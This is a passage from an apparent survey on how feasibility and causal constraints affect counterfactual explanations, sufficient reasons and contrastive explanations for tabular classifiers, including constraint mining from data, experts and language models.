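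*FCx* penalizes the generator if features connected in the causal graph have zero covariance or if unconnected features have non-zero covariance. Covariance measures whether two features tend to rise and fall together across a group of records. The penalty uses the causal graph loosely. Covariance is the same in both directions, so the penalty doesn't account for which feature is the cause. Features can also vary together without a direct connection. If age affects salary and salary affects savings, age and savings will usually be correlated, but the penalty pushes their covariance towards zero. The expert rules about age and education are therefore the more reliable part of the method, although *FCx* enforces them through penalties too.

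### Logical rules and ordered steps

Other researchers have put causal rules into answer-set programs. Sopam Dasgupta, Gopal Gupta and their collaborators have built several systems on s(CASP), a solver that works backwards from a query. *CFGs* (Dasgupta, Arias et al., 2024) describes a way to find a sequence of changes that leads to a counterfactual. *Causally Constrained Counterfactual Generation using ASP* (Dasgupta, Shakerin et al., 2024) presents C3G, which returns the final record without ordering the changes.

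The most developed version with ordered steps is P2C, short for "Path to Counterfactuals". Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues (2025), in *P2C*, illustrate it with an applicant called John, who has a debt of $5,000, a bank balance of $40,000 and a credit score of 599. The lender refuses anyone with a balance below $60,000 or a score below 620. A causal rule states that a person without debt has a score of at least 620. One possible path is:

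| Change | Kind of change | Debt | Balance | Credit score | Obeys the causal rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | | $5,000 | $40,000 | 599 | Yes |
| John clears his debt | Direct | $0 | $40,000 | 599 | No |
| The score responds | Automatic | $0 | $40,000 | 620 | Yes |
| John adds to his balance | Direct | $0 | $60,000 | 620 | Yes |

The second record breaks the causal rule, so P2C continues until the score has changed accordingly and omits that record from the finished plan. In Bertossi's programs, a constraint on intermediate records can block the route to an acceptable one. P2C avoids this weakness because it can pass through an inconsistent record without stopping there.

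P2C first searches for the counterfactual with the lowest cost, then looks for a path to it. The search starts with records that need one direct change and allows more only if it finds none. To speed this up, P2C merges values that no rule distinguishes. If the rules mention only "married", for instance, it can treat "unmarried" and "separated" as a single value. On the Adult data, merging reduced the number of possible records from 11.2 million to 6.4 million and the average time from 186 to 108 milliseconds.

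Order matters when one change makes another possible. Karimi and colleagues mention a patient who can have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control, but leave planning such sequences to future work. Order may matter for John too. If he first raises his balance to $60,000 and then pays off his debt from the same account, he will have $55,000 and the lender will refuse him again. The example has no rule connecting debt with the balance, so P2C has no basis for choosing between the two orders and could produce an unrealistic plan.

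C3G counts every change in the record toward a counterfactual's cost, while P2C counts only direct changes. *MC3G* (Dasgupta, Halim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related system of the same name, which has no ordered steps and also counts only direct changes. On the German credit data, the nearest counterfactual had a cost of 3.334 under C3G and 2.334 under P2C and MC3G. The costs differ by exactly one, as do the numbers of changes counted. The three systems may well have found the same records, with P2C and MC3G leaving one automatic change out of the cost. That is a more sensible way to measure effort, but it doesn't necessarily give the applicant different advice.

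P2C and MC3G can explain any classifier that uses tabular data because they first train a set of readable rules to imitate its decisions. But as published, both check a counterfactual only against these rules, not against the classifier itself. If the rules and the classifier give different decisions for the final record, the applicant may complete the whole plan and still be refused. Running the original classifier on the counterfactual, as Asael and colleagues do, would catch this error.

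### What logical rules leave out

*Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) defines *P* as a cause of *Q* if *Q* is true whenever *P* is true and false whenever *P* is false. This definition is symmetric, so *Q* is also a cause of *P*. In one of the paper's examples, changing an unmarried man's relationship to "husband" causes his marital status to change to "married". The reverse rule would fit the definition equally well. In practice, the programmer sets the direction by deciding which features a person may change directly.

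The "if and only if" reading can also exclude ordinary people. If the only rule for reaching a credit score of 620 or more is based on clearing debt, the program will exclude anyone who has both debt and such a score. The programmer would need to add a rule for every other way of reaching that score.

Rules like the one about John's score also give a threshold instead of a prediction. If John already had a score of 700, it would still satisfy the rule after he cleared his debt, so the program would not predict any improvement. An equation with a background term could predict how much his own score would rise. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, computing counterfactuals in a logic language that includes probabilities.

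One advantage of logical rules over the usual causal models is that they can contain loops. For example, a low credit score can lead to higher debt, which lowers the score further. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that two short rules can express this, while a graph without loops cannot. But the rules don't specify how much the debt and score worsen with each cycle.

### When the causal model is unknown

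The main objection to all of these methods is that people rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this as the chief limitation of their approach, but reply that other methods make causal assumptions too, since treating features as independent means assuming that no feature affects another. This is a good argument against presenting the simpler methods as neutral, but people still rarely know the equations that the causal methods need.

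Data can supply only some of the causal knowledge these constraints require. A correlation between salary and savings doesn't show which affects the other. An experiment that gave pay rises at random could establish the direction and measure the average effect, but not show how a rise would affect a particular applicant's savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove this limit with two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment but different outcomes for an individual.

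Two causal models can predict the same experimental results but disagree about what would happen to a particular applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have high savings and half have low savings, whether or not they receive a pay rise. In one model, a pay rise affects nobody's savings. In the other, it changes low savings to high and high savings to low. Both models predict the same results for any experiment that compares people with and without a pay rise. But for an applicant who has low savings now, the first model predicts low savings after a pay rise and the second predicts high savings. Following the same people over time would distinguish the models only if each person's background terms stayed the same.

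*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes such assumptions about individuals as additional to those in the causal graph. Two analysts who agree on every arrow in the graph can therefore give the same applicant different advice.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations unless the features a person changes don't affect other features. In the loan example, no other feature depends on savings, so an applicant who raises them to $30,000 and keeps the same salary will certainly qualify. Whether the easier change, earning $10,000 more, is enough depends on the savings equation. The next table shows how the necessary pay rise grows as less is known about that equation.

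| What is known about savings | Pay rise that is certain to be enough |
|---|---|
| They grow by 30% of any pay rise | $10,000 |
| They grow by at least 20% of it | $12,500 |
| They grow by at least 10% of it | $16,667 |
| They do not fall | $25,000 |
| Nothing | None |

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to look for an action that works under several models. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues consider a whole family of possible equations, each with a weight that reflects how well it fits the data. They assume that the background terms are added to the equations and follow a normal distribution. An action is acceptable if it meets this condition:

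average approval score ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of the score

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious. Suppose savings rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are equally likely, and the score is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A pay rise of $12,500 succeeds under two of the three rates, so its scores average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47. It passes if γ is 0 but fails if γ is 1, which raises the threshold to 0.97. A pay rise of $16,667 succeeds under all three rates and passes for both values of γ.

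The other method requires only the causal graph. It estimates the average effect of an action on people with features similar to the applicant's. It needs no assumption about the form of the equations, but the applicant may not respond as the group does on average. In experiments with artificial and partly artificial loan data, both methods gave more reliable advice than a single fitted model, which often recommended actions that failed or took more effort than necessary. The group method was the better choice when the equations did not simply add the background terms.

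If even the causal graph is incomplete, Mahajan and colleagues use the equations they know and treat the remaining features as having no causes. This allows the search to continue, but it again assumes independence where the causal relationships are unknown.

A logical rule can be a safer substitute if the advice relies only on that rule. Many people could agree on the rule "savings do not fall when salary rises" without knowing anyone's savings rate. The rule is enough to show that a pay rise of $25,000 will work, but because it doesn't specify the savings rate, this target is two and a half times as high as the true equation would require.

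## How constraints alter the smallest explanations

Another way to explain a decision also relies on guarantees like the one about the $25,000 pay rise. It lists feature values that settle the decision regardless of what the rest of the record contains. Constraints tend to shorten these lists but enlarge the changes that counterfactuals require.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

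A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision and from which nothing can be left out. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the idea with a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and who also have a high grade-point average (GPA), work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his GPA is not high. The classifier admits him, and there are two sufficient reasons:

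- He passed the exam and has applied before.
- He passed the exam and has work experience.

Either pair guarantees admission, even if everything else about Greg were different. In general, a set of features *S* guarantees the decision on a record *x* if it meets this condition:

for every record *z*: if *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

It is a sufficient reason if no smaller set within *S* also meets the condition. Many papers call this an abductive explanation.

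A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can reverse the decision, again with nothing left to remove. A set *C* can reverse the decision if it meets this condition:

for some record *z*: *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* outside *C*, and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Greg's case has two contrastive explanations. The college would have refused him if he had failed the exam, so {exam} is one. It would also have refused him if he had been a first-time applicant without work experience, so {previous application, work experience} is the other. Bertossi's responsibility score uses the same sets, which he calls minimal sets of changes.

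A contrastive explanation names only the features to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out that a contrastive explanation guarantees only a single record with a different label. They strengthen it by adding the new values and a list of features that must stay as they are. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 or if *c* is 1, and the original record has *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0. Changing *b* to 1 then guarantees the new label as long as *a* stays at 1, whatever the value of *c*.

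### Why the two kinds move in opposite directions

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add background knowledge to both definitions. If *K*(*z*) means that the record *z* satisfies all the constraints, the conditions become:

sufficient: for every *z* with *K*(*z*): if *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)

contrastive: for some *z* with *K*(*z*): *z*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for all *i* outside *C*, and *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

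A guarantee about every record becomes easier to give when there are fewer records to check. A record with a different label becomes harder to find for the same reason. Yu and colleagues turn this into two proofs. The one for sufficient reasons has three steps:

1. Suppose *S* guarantees the decision for every record in the feature space.
2. The possible records are part of the feature space, so *S* guarantees the decision for them too.
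3. Some features in *S* may now be unnecessary. Removing them one at a time, for as long as the guarantee holds, leaves a sufficient reason under the constraints that lies within *S*.

The proof for contrastive explanations starts from the constrained side:

1. Suppose *C* is a contrastive explanation under the constraints. Then some possible record differs from *x* only in features from *C* and has a different label.
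2. That record is also in the full feature space, so *C* can reverse the decision without the constraints.
3. Removing unnecessary features from *C* leaves an unconstrained contrastive explanation that lies within *C*.

Constraints never lengthen the shortest sufficient reason or shorten the shortest contrastive explanation. In Bertossi's example with three yes/no features, excluding one record replaced a single change with two larger sets of changes, both of which include the original change.

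In the extreme case, the constraints allow no record with a different label. No contrastive explanation then exists, and the empty set is a sufficient reason because the constraints alone guarantee the decision. If *K* describes one person's feasible set, this applies to anyone with a fixed prediction, such as the refused applicants in Kothari and colleagues' example.

### Each kind determines the other

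Each of Greg's two sufficient reasons includes the exam and either his previous application or his work experience, so each shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

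The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis, but a short argument shows why the result holds. Suppose a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation had no feature in common. Changing the features in the contrastive explanation could then reverse the decision while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, which contradicts its guarantee. Conversely, suppose a set of features includes at least one from every contrastive explanation but doesn't guarantee the decision. Then some record matches the original on all of these features but gets a different decision. The features that differ must include a contrastive explanation that has no feature in the set, which contradicts the assumption.

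Both steps still work if "record" means "possible record", so the relationship also holds under constraints, as Yu and colleagues note. A program can therefore calculate either kind of explanation from a complete list of the other.

Yu and colleagues use two small classifiers to show that their proofs can't be reversed. One classifies *a* + *b* + *c* as odd or even, and the other returns 1 if at least two of the three features are 1. The table lists all the explanations, worked out from the definitions.

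| Classifier and record | Constraint | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, (1, 1, 1) | None | {a, b, c} | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| Odd or even, (1, 1, 1) | *a* = *b* | {c} | {c} |
| At least two, (1, 1, 0) | None | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| At least two, (1, 1, 0) | If *c* = 0, then *a* = *b* = 1 | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b, c} |

In the odd-or-even example without a constraint, changing any one feature reverses the answer. Once *a* must equal *b*, changing *a* alone produces an impossible record. Changing both adds or subtracts 2, which leaves an odd total odd. Changing *c* alone still reverses the answer, and any larger set that works also contains *c*. The constraint therefore removes {a} as an explanation without replacing it with a larger one that includes *a*. Yu and colleagues report that no such case arose in their tests.

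In the other example, the constraint makes {c} a sufficient reason, although *c* was not part of the original one. If *c* is 0, the constraint sets *a* and *b* to 1, so two of the three features are 1. Reversing the answer requires changing all three features, giving (0, 0, 1).

### An income prediction with rules about families

Yu and colleagues also work through a rule list, a classifier that checks its rules in order and applies the first one that fits. This one predicts income from a simplified version of the Adult census data:

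1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

The record describes a separated man whose relationship is "not in family", so the second rule predicts less than $50,000. Without constraints, the sufficient reason consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. Changing any one of them can reverse the prediction.

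Yu and colleagues then add a constraint that men who are "not in family" are separated. This rule comes from a handful of records and is false in general, since many men who live alone have never married, but it illustrates the calculation. The man's relationship and sex now imply his status, so those two features form a sufficient reason by themselves. Changing only his status to "married" would break the constraint, so {status} is no longer a contrastive explanation.

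The paper gives {status, relationship} as a contrastive explanation under this constraint, but that set isn't minimal. Changing the relationship to "husband" is enough, because the constraint applies only to men who are "not in family". The resulting record describes a separated husband, which the constraint allows. The example also needs the rule that husbands are married, which the paper extracts from the same records in an earlier example. The next table shows the corrected version and adds a case in which sex must stay the same.

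| Constraints | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | {status, relationship, sex} | {status}, {relationship}, {sex} |
| Men "not in family" are separated | {relationship, sex} | {relationship}, {sex} |
| Also, husbands are married | {relationship, sex}, {status, sex} | {status, relationship}, {sex} |
| Also, sex may not change | {relationship}, {status} | {status, relationship} |

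With both family rules in force, he can become a husband only by also becoming married, which is the result Yu and colleagues wanted.

The last row seems to give better advice because it doesn't suggest a change of sex, but it also hides the classifier's dependence on sex. The classifier would predict at least $50,000 for a woman with an otherwise identical record, yet neither sufficient reason mentions sex. A constraint that holds a feature fixed removes it from the explanation even when the decision depends on it, so someone checking the classifier for discrimination should leave that constraint out.

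### Impossible records as "don't care"

A classifier gives labels even to impossible records, so anyone calculating sufficient reasons has to decide what to do with those labels. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) argue that the labels should have no influence, so two classifiers that agree on every record that can occur should have the same reasons for their decisions. They treat impossible records the way circuit designers treat "don't care" inputs, whose output doesn't matter.

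To explain an approval, one method replaces the classifier's rule "approve" with "if the record is possible, approve". Impossible records satisfy this rule automatically, so they never prevent an explanation from guaranteeing the decision. For a refusal, the new rule is "if the record is possible, refuse". In both cases, impossible records get the same label as the decision being explained.

Another option is to count impossible records as refusals, as a lender's software might do with a form that contains contradictions. This gives the longest reasons for approvals, because a sufficient reason must exclude every record that the classifier refuses, and each additional refusal can force it to include more features. The original classifier refuses only some of the impossible records, so ignoring the constraints gives reasons of intermediate length.

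Gorji and Rubin illustrate this with a technology company that decides which computer science graduates to interview. Its classifier looks at four courses: Logic, Probability, Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Knowledge Representation (KR). It offers an interview to anyone who took one of these combinations:

- Logic and KR
- Probability and KR
- Probability and AI, but not Logic

The university requires every student to take Probability or Logic. Students who take AI must take Probability, and those who take KR must take AI or Logic. These rules allow nine of the 16 combinations of courses. The table shows the sufficient reasons for three graduates whom the company would interview. The third column is a new calculation, and the others come from the paper.

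| Courses taken | Constraints ignored | Impossible records count as refusals | Impossible records are "don't care" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, AI | Probability, AI, no Logic | Probability, AI, no Logic | AI, no Logic |
| Logic, KR | Logic, KR | Logic, KR, no AI | KR |
| All four | Logic, KR; or Probability, KR | Logic, Probability, KR; or Probability, AI, KR | KR |

KR is enough by itself because it requires either Logic or AI. A student who took KR and Logic has the first combination on the company's list. A student who took KR and AI must also have taken Probability, and so has the second.

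For the graduate who took only Logic and KR, counting impossible records as refusals adds the condition "no AI" to the reason. A record with AI but without Probability is impossible and would count as a refusal, so the reason has to exclude it. The applicant would conclude that not taking AI helped them, although taking AI would not have hurt any real student who took both Logic and KR.

The difference is larger with one-hot encoding. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on data from 6,945 patients to predict recovery from head injuries, with five features encoded as 25 columns. For one patient with a predicted good outcome, the shortest sufficient reason had three conditions when impossible records were treated as "don't care" cases and four when the constraints were ignored. When impossible records counted as bad outcomes, the only sufficient reason listed all 25 columns, because changing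 any one of them would leave a feature with two categories or none.

### Too many reasons

Constraints that shorten sufficient reasons can increase their number. Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree to predict whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. For one board, where X has filled the top row, they found eight sufficient reasons without constraints. The rule that no square can hold both an X and an O raised the number to 11, and a rule that the players take turns and X goes first raised it to 46.

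One of the 46 explanations for X's win is that O holds the bottom-right corner and the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty. In a finished game, this proves that X has won, because O cannot have completed a line and a draw would have filled the board. But the explanation includes none of the squares X holds.

Cooper and Amgoud object that constraints create many superfluous reasons. Their most extreme example can be restated using a course with 20 modules. A student's record has one yes/no feature for each module and another for whether the student passed at least ten of them. The classifier uses only this last feature. Without constraints, the only sufficient reason for a successful student's classification is that the last feature is "yes".

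Under the constraint, the last feature is "yes" exactly when the student has passed at least ten modules, so any ten passes now guarantee the decision too. A student who passed all 20 modules has 184,756 further sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing ten modules from 20. This number grows exponentially with the number of modules. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) describes an even stricter constraint, that the features must be all true or all false. Any single feature is then a sufficient reason for any decision.

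Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare the sets of possible records that each reason covers. Suppose a classifier selects anyone who is a woman or pregnant. Both "woman" and "pregnant" are sufficient reasons for selecting a pregnant woman, but "woman" covers everyone that "pregnant" covers and more, so they discard "pregnant". They also remove unnecessary features and keep only one of any group of reasons that cover exactly the same records. In the example with the modules, this leaves just the last feature, because any particular set of ten modules covers only some of the successful students.

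*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) uses a similar test. The paper calls a decision universally fair if all the reasons that pass the test are fair. Without the test, one superfluous reason that mentioned a protected feature could make a decision look unfair.

### What the remedy costs

Choosing reasons by coverage favours general reasons over short ones. In the head-injury example, the two reasons share two conditions and differ only on age. The three-condition reason requires the patient to be in the first of seven age groups, while the four-condition reason excludes only the sixth and seventh. The longer reason covers more patients, so Cooper and Amgoud's test discards the shorter one, and the explanation ends up as long as it would have been without the constraints. Gorji and Rubin preferred to return both reasons, arguing that choosing between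 brevity and generality requires a further assumption about what people want.

The most general reason may also omit the features that the classifier uses. Suppose another classifier ignores the last feature and counts the modules instead. It agrees with the first classifier on every possible record, so the test again leaves only the last feature, which this classifier never uses. That is acceptable if the explanation is meant to describe which students succeed, but a developer looking for a fault in the software would need the reasons calculated without constraints.

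Discarding sufficient reasons also means that the minimal hitting sets of those that remain may no longer be contrastive explanations. In the income example with both family rules, the sufficient reasons are {relationship, sex} and {status, sex}. All men who are "not in family" are separated, but a separated man may have another relationship, such as "unmarried". The test therefore keeps only {status, sex}. The minimal hitting sets of this reason are {status} and {sex}, but changing the man's status alone would break a constraint. Computing contrastive explanations therefore requires the full list of sufficient reasons.

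The test is also harder to compute. To check whether a set of features guarantees a decision, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is a possible record with the same values for those features but a different label. To check that no other reason has greater coverage, it must find a counterexample for every rival set that would cover more. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this problem is complete for the class Π₂ᴾ, which researchers believe contains harder problems than the NP-complete ones. Finding one explanation that passes takes no more of these tests than there are features.

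Cooper and Amgoud therefore offer a faster version that checks only a sample of records. With *m* records and *n* features, the time to find an explanation grows no faster than *m*²*n*². This version also works when nobody can inspect the classifier, but it can give contradictory explanations. If a sample contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus, "it feeds its young milk" may explain why the mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" why the eagle is not. A platypus does both, so at least one of these explanations fails for it.

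### How much the sizes change in practice

Even without constraints, contrastive explanations are usually much shorter than sufficient reasons. When Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, sufficient reasons for tree ensembles averaged 9.0 features and contrastive explanations averaged 2.0. For neural networks, the averages were 19.7 and 2.1.

Yu and colleagues measured how constraints change this gap. They started with 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six ranges, which produced 62 versions. A program extracted constraints from the data as if–then rules. The researchers trained three types of classifier on each version and looked for the 20 smallest explanations of each kind for every test record. The table shows the average size of the smallest one, before and after adding the constraints, for two of the classifier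 types.

| Dataset | Decision lists: sufficient | Decision lists: contrastive | Boosted trees: sufficient | Boosted trees: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 |

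"Decision list" is another name for a rule list like the one in the income example. On the Adult data, the constraints cut the average size of a sufficient reason for these classifiers by about half. Before the constraints, the contrastive average was 1.00, so changing a single feature could reverse practically every prediction. The average rose to 1.60 with the constraints because, for many people, every such change led to a record that the constraints forbid.

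Some individual changes were much larger. Across all the datasets, the smallest sufficient reason for a decision list fell from 14 features to two in some cases, and the smallest contrastive explanation rose from one feature to 14 in others. An explanation that required 14 changes at once would be of little practical use to an applicant, but the single change offered without the constraints would have been impossible if those constraints were correct.

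The proofs guarantee the direction of these results. The tests measure the size of the effect, which depends on the rules that the program extracted. The proofs hold for any rules that the original record satisfies, even if those rules are false for other people. A false rule can therefore shorten a sufficient reason as much as a true one, so brevity alone is not evidence that the explanation has improved.

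## Where constraints come from and what a wrong one does

Some rules are false, like the one about separated men in the income example, and no list of rules is complete. How much people can trust an explanation therefore depends partly on where its constraints come from. The source may be an expert, a database, the person affected, a data-mining program or, more recently, a language model.

### Experts, databases and the applicant

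Experts can supply rules that the data don't contain. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, worked with a company that sends marketing emails for its customers. Their classifier identifies campaigns that almost nobody will open, and a counterfactual might suggest a shorter subject line or a different sending time. Marketers know which of these changes would break a brand's guidelines or annoy a particular audience. The researchers' method, DANCE, accepts this knowledge as a graph of dependencies between features and can also learn the graph from data.

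The usual weakness of expert rules is that they leave cases out. People write rules against the mistakes they can imagine. Few would think to forbid a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms, for example, before seeing a program propose one.

A database's schema, the formal description of its tables, already contains some constraints. It may require ages to be whole numbers and ID numbers to be unique, and the database software rejects entries that break these requirements. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025), a paper about combining databases, points out that users generally follow many common-sense and business rules that the schema doesn't include. These missing rules are a problem for explanations too. An ontology, which formally defines the concepts in a field and the relations between them, can supply some of them, for example by defining a husband as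 a married man. But schemas and ontologies mostly describe valid records, not possible changes. For example, a database has to let a clerk lower a customer's age, because the first entry may have been a mistake.

Some limits are known only to the applicant. Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants to sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each one a difficulty score. A program then turns the answers into weights, so that a difficult change is penalized more than an easy one of the same size. The researchers argue that applicants have no reason to lie, since false answers would only produce advice they couldn't use.

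Even when people answer honestly, one score per feature can't represent both how hard the feature is to change and how far it can change. Someone might find it easy to raise their income, but only by 10%, and very hard to raise their savings, but by as much as 50%. Separate scores also can't show that an applicant could work longer hours or study for a degree, but not both.

In a test on data from real loan applicants, the program found a successful change for 88% of people, but this fell to 75% when the researchers randomly restricted which features each person could change. They had no representative data on what people can really change, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

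### Mining rules that have no exceptions

A program can find far more rules than an expert would write. Yu and colleagues extract theirs as follows:

1. Remove the column that contains the decision, so that the rules describe only the features.
2. Choose a feature and one of its values, such as "relationship = husband", and treat this value as the label to predict.
3. Use a MaxSAT solver to find a short if–then rule that predicts the value without exception in the data. The rule must be minimal, which means that dropping any condition would create an exception.
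4. Block that rule and search for another, until none remain or the program reaches a set limit.
5. Repeat the process for every other value and feature.

The program also blocks duplicate rules. The rule "if married and male, then husband" forbids the combination of married, male and not a husband. So do the rules "if married and not a husband, then female" and "if male and not a husband, then not married". Once the solver finds one of these three rules, the program blocks them all.

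Without a limit, this process produced an average of 2,116 rules per dataset. Limiting each rule to five feature values, including the one it predicts, reduced the average only to 1,964. The limit affected some datasets more than others. On the COMPAS data, at least about 98% of the rules that helped to shorten explanations involved four values or fewer. On the Recidivism data, more than a quarter involved six or seven.

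### What 99% accuracy means

Every mined rule fits the data it came from, so only other data can test it. Yu and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, extracted rules from four and checked them on the fifth, using each part once as the test. They report an average accuracy of 99.08%. The paper defines accuracy as the share of test records that violate a rule, but this must be a mistake for the share that satisfy it.

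This figure can be high even when a rule is often wrong where it applies, because an if–then rule counts as satisfied for everyone to whom it doesn't apply. If a rule applies to 2% of people and is wrong about half of them, its accuracy is still 99%.

The number of rules matters even more. If a new record has probability *p*ᵢ of breaking rule *i*, then:

expected number of broken rules = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

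By linearity of expectation, the average number of rules a new record breaks is the sum of the rules' failure rates, even when the rules are related to one another. For example, if 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of people, a new record breaks 20 of them on average. This example is not an estimate for any particular dataset, because the paper gives only the average number of rules across all the datasets, and the datasets with the most rules may also have the most accurate rules.

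The average also doesn't measure how many people the errors affect. Every new record might break 20 rules, or 5% of records might break 400 each while the rest break none. The errors are probably somewhat clustered, because many rules involve the same features and one unusual combination can break all of them. The explanation program enforces the rules together, so a more useful measure would be the share of new records that satisfy every rule, which would be 0% in the first case and 95% in the second.

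### A custom recorded as an impossibility

The rule that married men are husbands comes from Yu and colleagues' example table of six records. The table contains one married man, and his relationship is recorded as "husband".

A larger sample could support the same rule with thousands of cases. The Adult records date from 1994, ten years before any US state allowed same-sex couples to marry, so the data could not contain a man legally married to another man. The rule also depends on how the survey classified people. For example, the survey might have recorded a married man who lives with his parents as "Own child" in the relationship feature. A program that has only the records can't distinguish an impossible combination from one that the law of the time prevented or that the survey coded differently.

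Suppose a lender applies this rule to a married man whose relationship is not "husband". The rule makes his record "impossible", so Yu and colleagues' proofs, which assume that the original record satisfies the constraints, no longer apply to him. By the definition of a sufficient reason, his marital status, sex and relationship together guarantee the decision, because no permitted record shares all three values and so none can be a counterexample. For the same reason, they would also guarantee the opposite decision. Every permitted counterfactual must change at least one of the three, so the program could never show that longer working hours alone would have been enough.

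The program can prevent this by testing the applicant's own record against the rules before it explains a decision. If the record breaks a rule, either the record contains a mistake or the rule is false, and the program should not use that rule until someone finds out which.

### Mining rules that allow exceptions

A search that accepts only rules without exceptions can also miss correct rules, because real data contain mistakes. Xiao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery*, illustrate this with a table of five items, in which one apple is listed as a fruit and another as a vegetable. The mistake violates the rule that items with the same name belong to the same category, so an exact search misses that rule. The search instead finds narrower rules that the mistake does not violate, such as one that applies only when the two items also share a value in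 an unrelated column.

Their program, FastADC, mines denial constraints that may have a few exceptions. It first lists the comparisons that make sense between two records, such as "same name" or "larger price". It then works out which of these comparisons hold for each pair of records. Many pairs produce the same list, so the program stores each distinct list once, with a count. Finally, it searches for minimal sets of comparisons that almost never hold together. It measures exceptions like this:

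error = number of ordered pairs that break the rule / total number of ordered pairs

The five items form 20 ordered pairs, and the two apples break the rule in either order, so the error is 2/20, or 10%. FastADC keeps the rule if the user's threshold is at least that high.

With a threshold, a rule can pass despite a few typing mistakes, but it can also pass when the exceptions are real people, such as men married to men, because the program can't distinguish the two. Counting pairs of records makes individuals even easier to overlook, since each record in a table of 1,000 appears in only 0.2% of the ordered pairs.

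Asael and colleagues used FastADC to find their two-record constraints. For the Adult and housing data, they kept the meaningful ones and added one-record rules by hand. For a larger census dataset, FastADC found 2,566 constraints, and they kept a random sample of 200 to keep the problem manageable for the solver. Their guarantee of no violations therefore covers only those 200, and a counterfactual could still break any of the other 2,366. Some of those violations could matter, because random sampling is as likely to discard a sensible rule as one that holds only by accident in the data.

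### Asking a language model for rules

Language models learn from large amounts of text, so they can suggest rules that a small dataset couldn't establish. Most research on this concerns cleaning data or generating artificial records, which require the same kinds of rules as counterfactual explanations. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), for instance, gives a model a description of a table and prompts it for rules of a particular type, such as a check that every state appears in a reference list.

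Asking a language model for a complete list of constraints works poorly. *Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model* (2026) warns that such lists can be incomplete and inaccurate, and that individual suggestions may be too strict or rest on false assumptions. In *From Noisy Oracles to Useful Constraints*, Afonja, Cüppers and Fritz therefore treat language models as noisy substitutes for experts and verify their suggestions before selecting any.

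Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, measured how much testing helps. Their language model receives a description of each column and 100 sample records, then suggests rules in a form that a computer can check. A separate program tests each rule on the whole table. If more than 0.5% of the relevant records break the rule, the model receives up to 20 of them as counterexamples and can revise the rule up to three times. For rules about categories, the relevant records are only those to which the rule applies, so the test catches a rule that is wrong for half of them even if it applies to a small part of the table.

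The researchers compared this procedure with a single prompt on three datasets with 42 known constraints. They tested the resulting rules on new records, half of which violated a constraint. The table shows the share of violations the rules detected.

| Kind of constraint | GPT-5.6 Luna: one prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna: test and revise | Claude Sonnet 5: one prompt | Claude Sonnet 5: test and revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
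| Equations between numbers | 95.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 99.6% |
| Inequalities between numbers | 68.4% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 91.9% |
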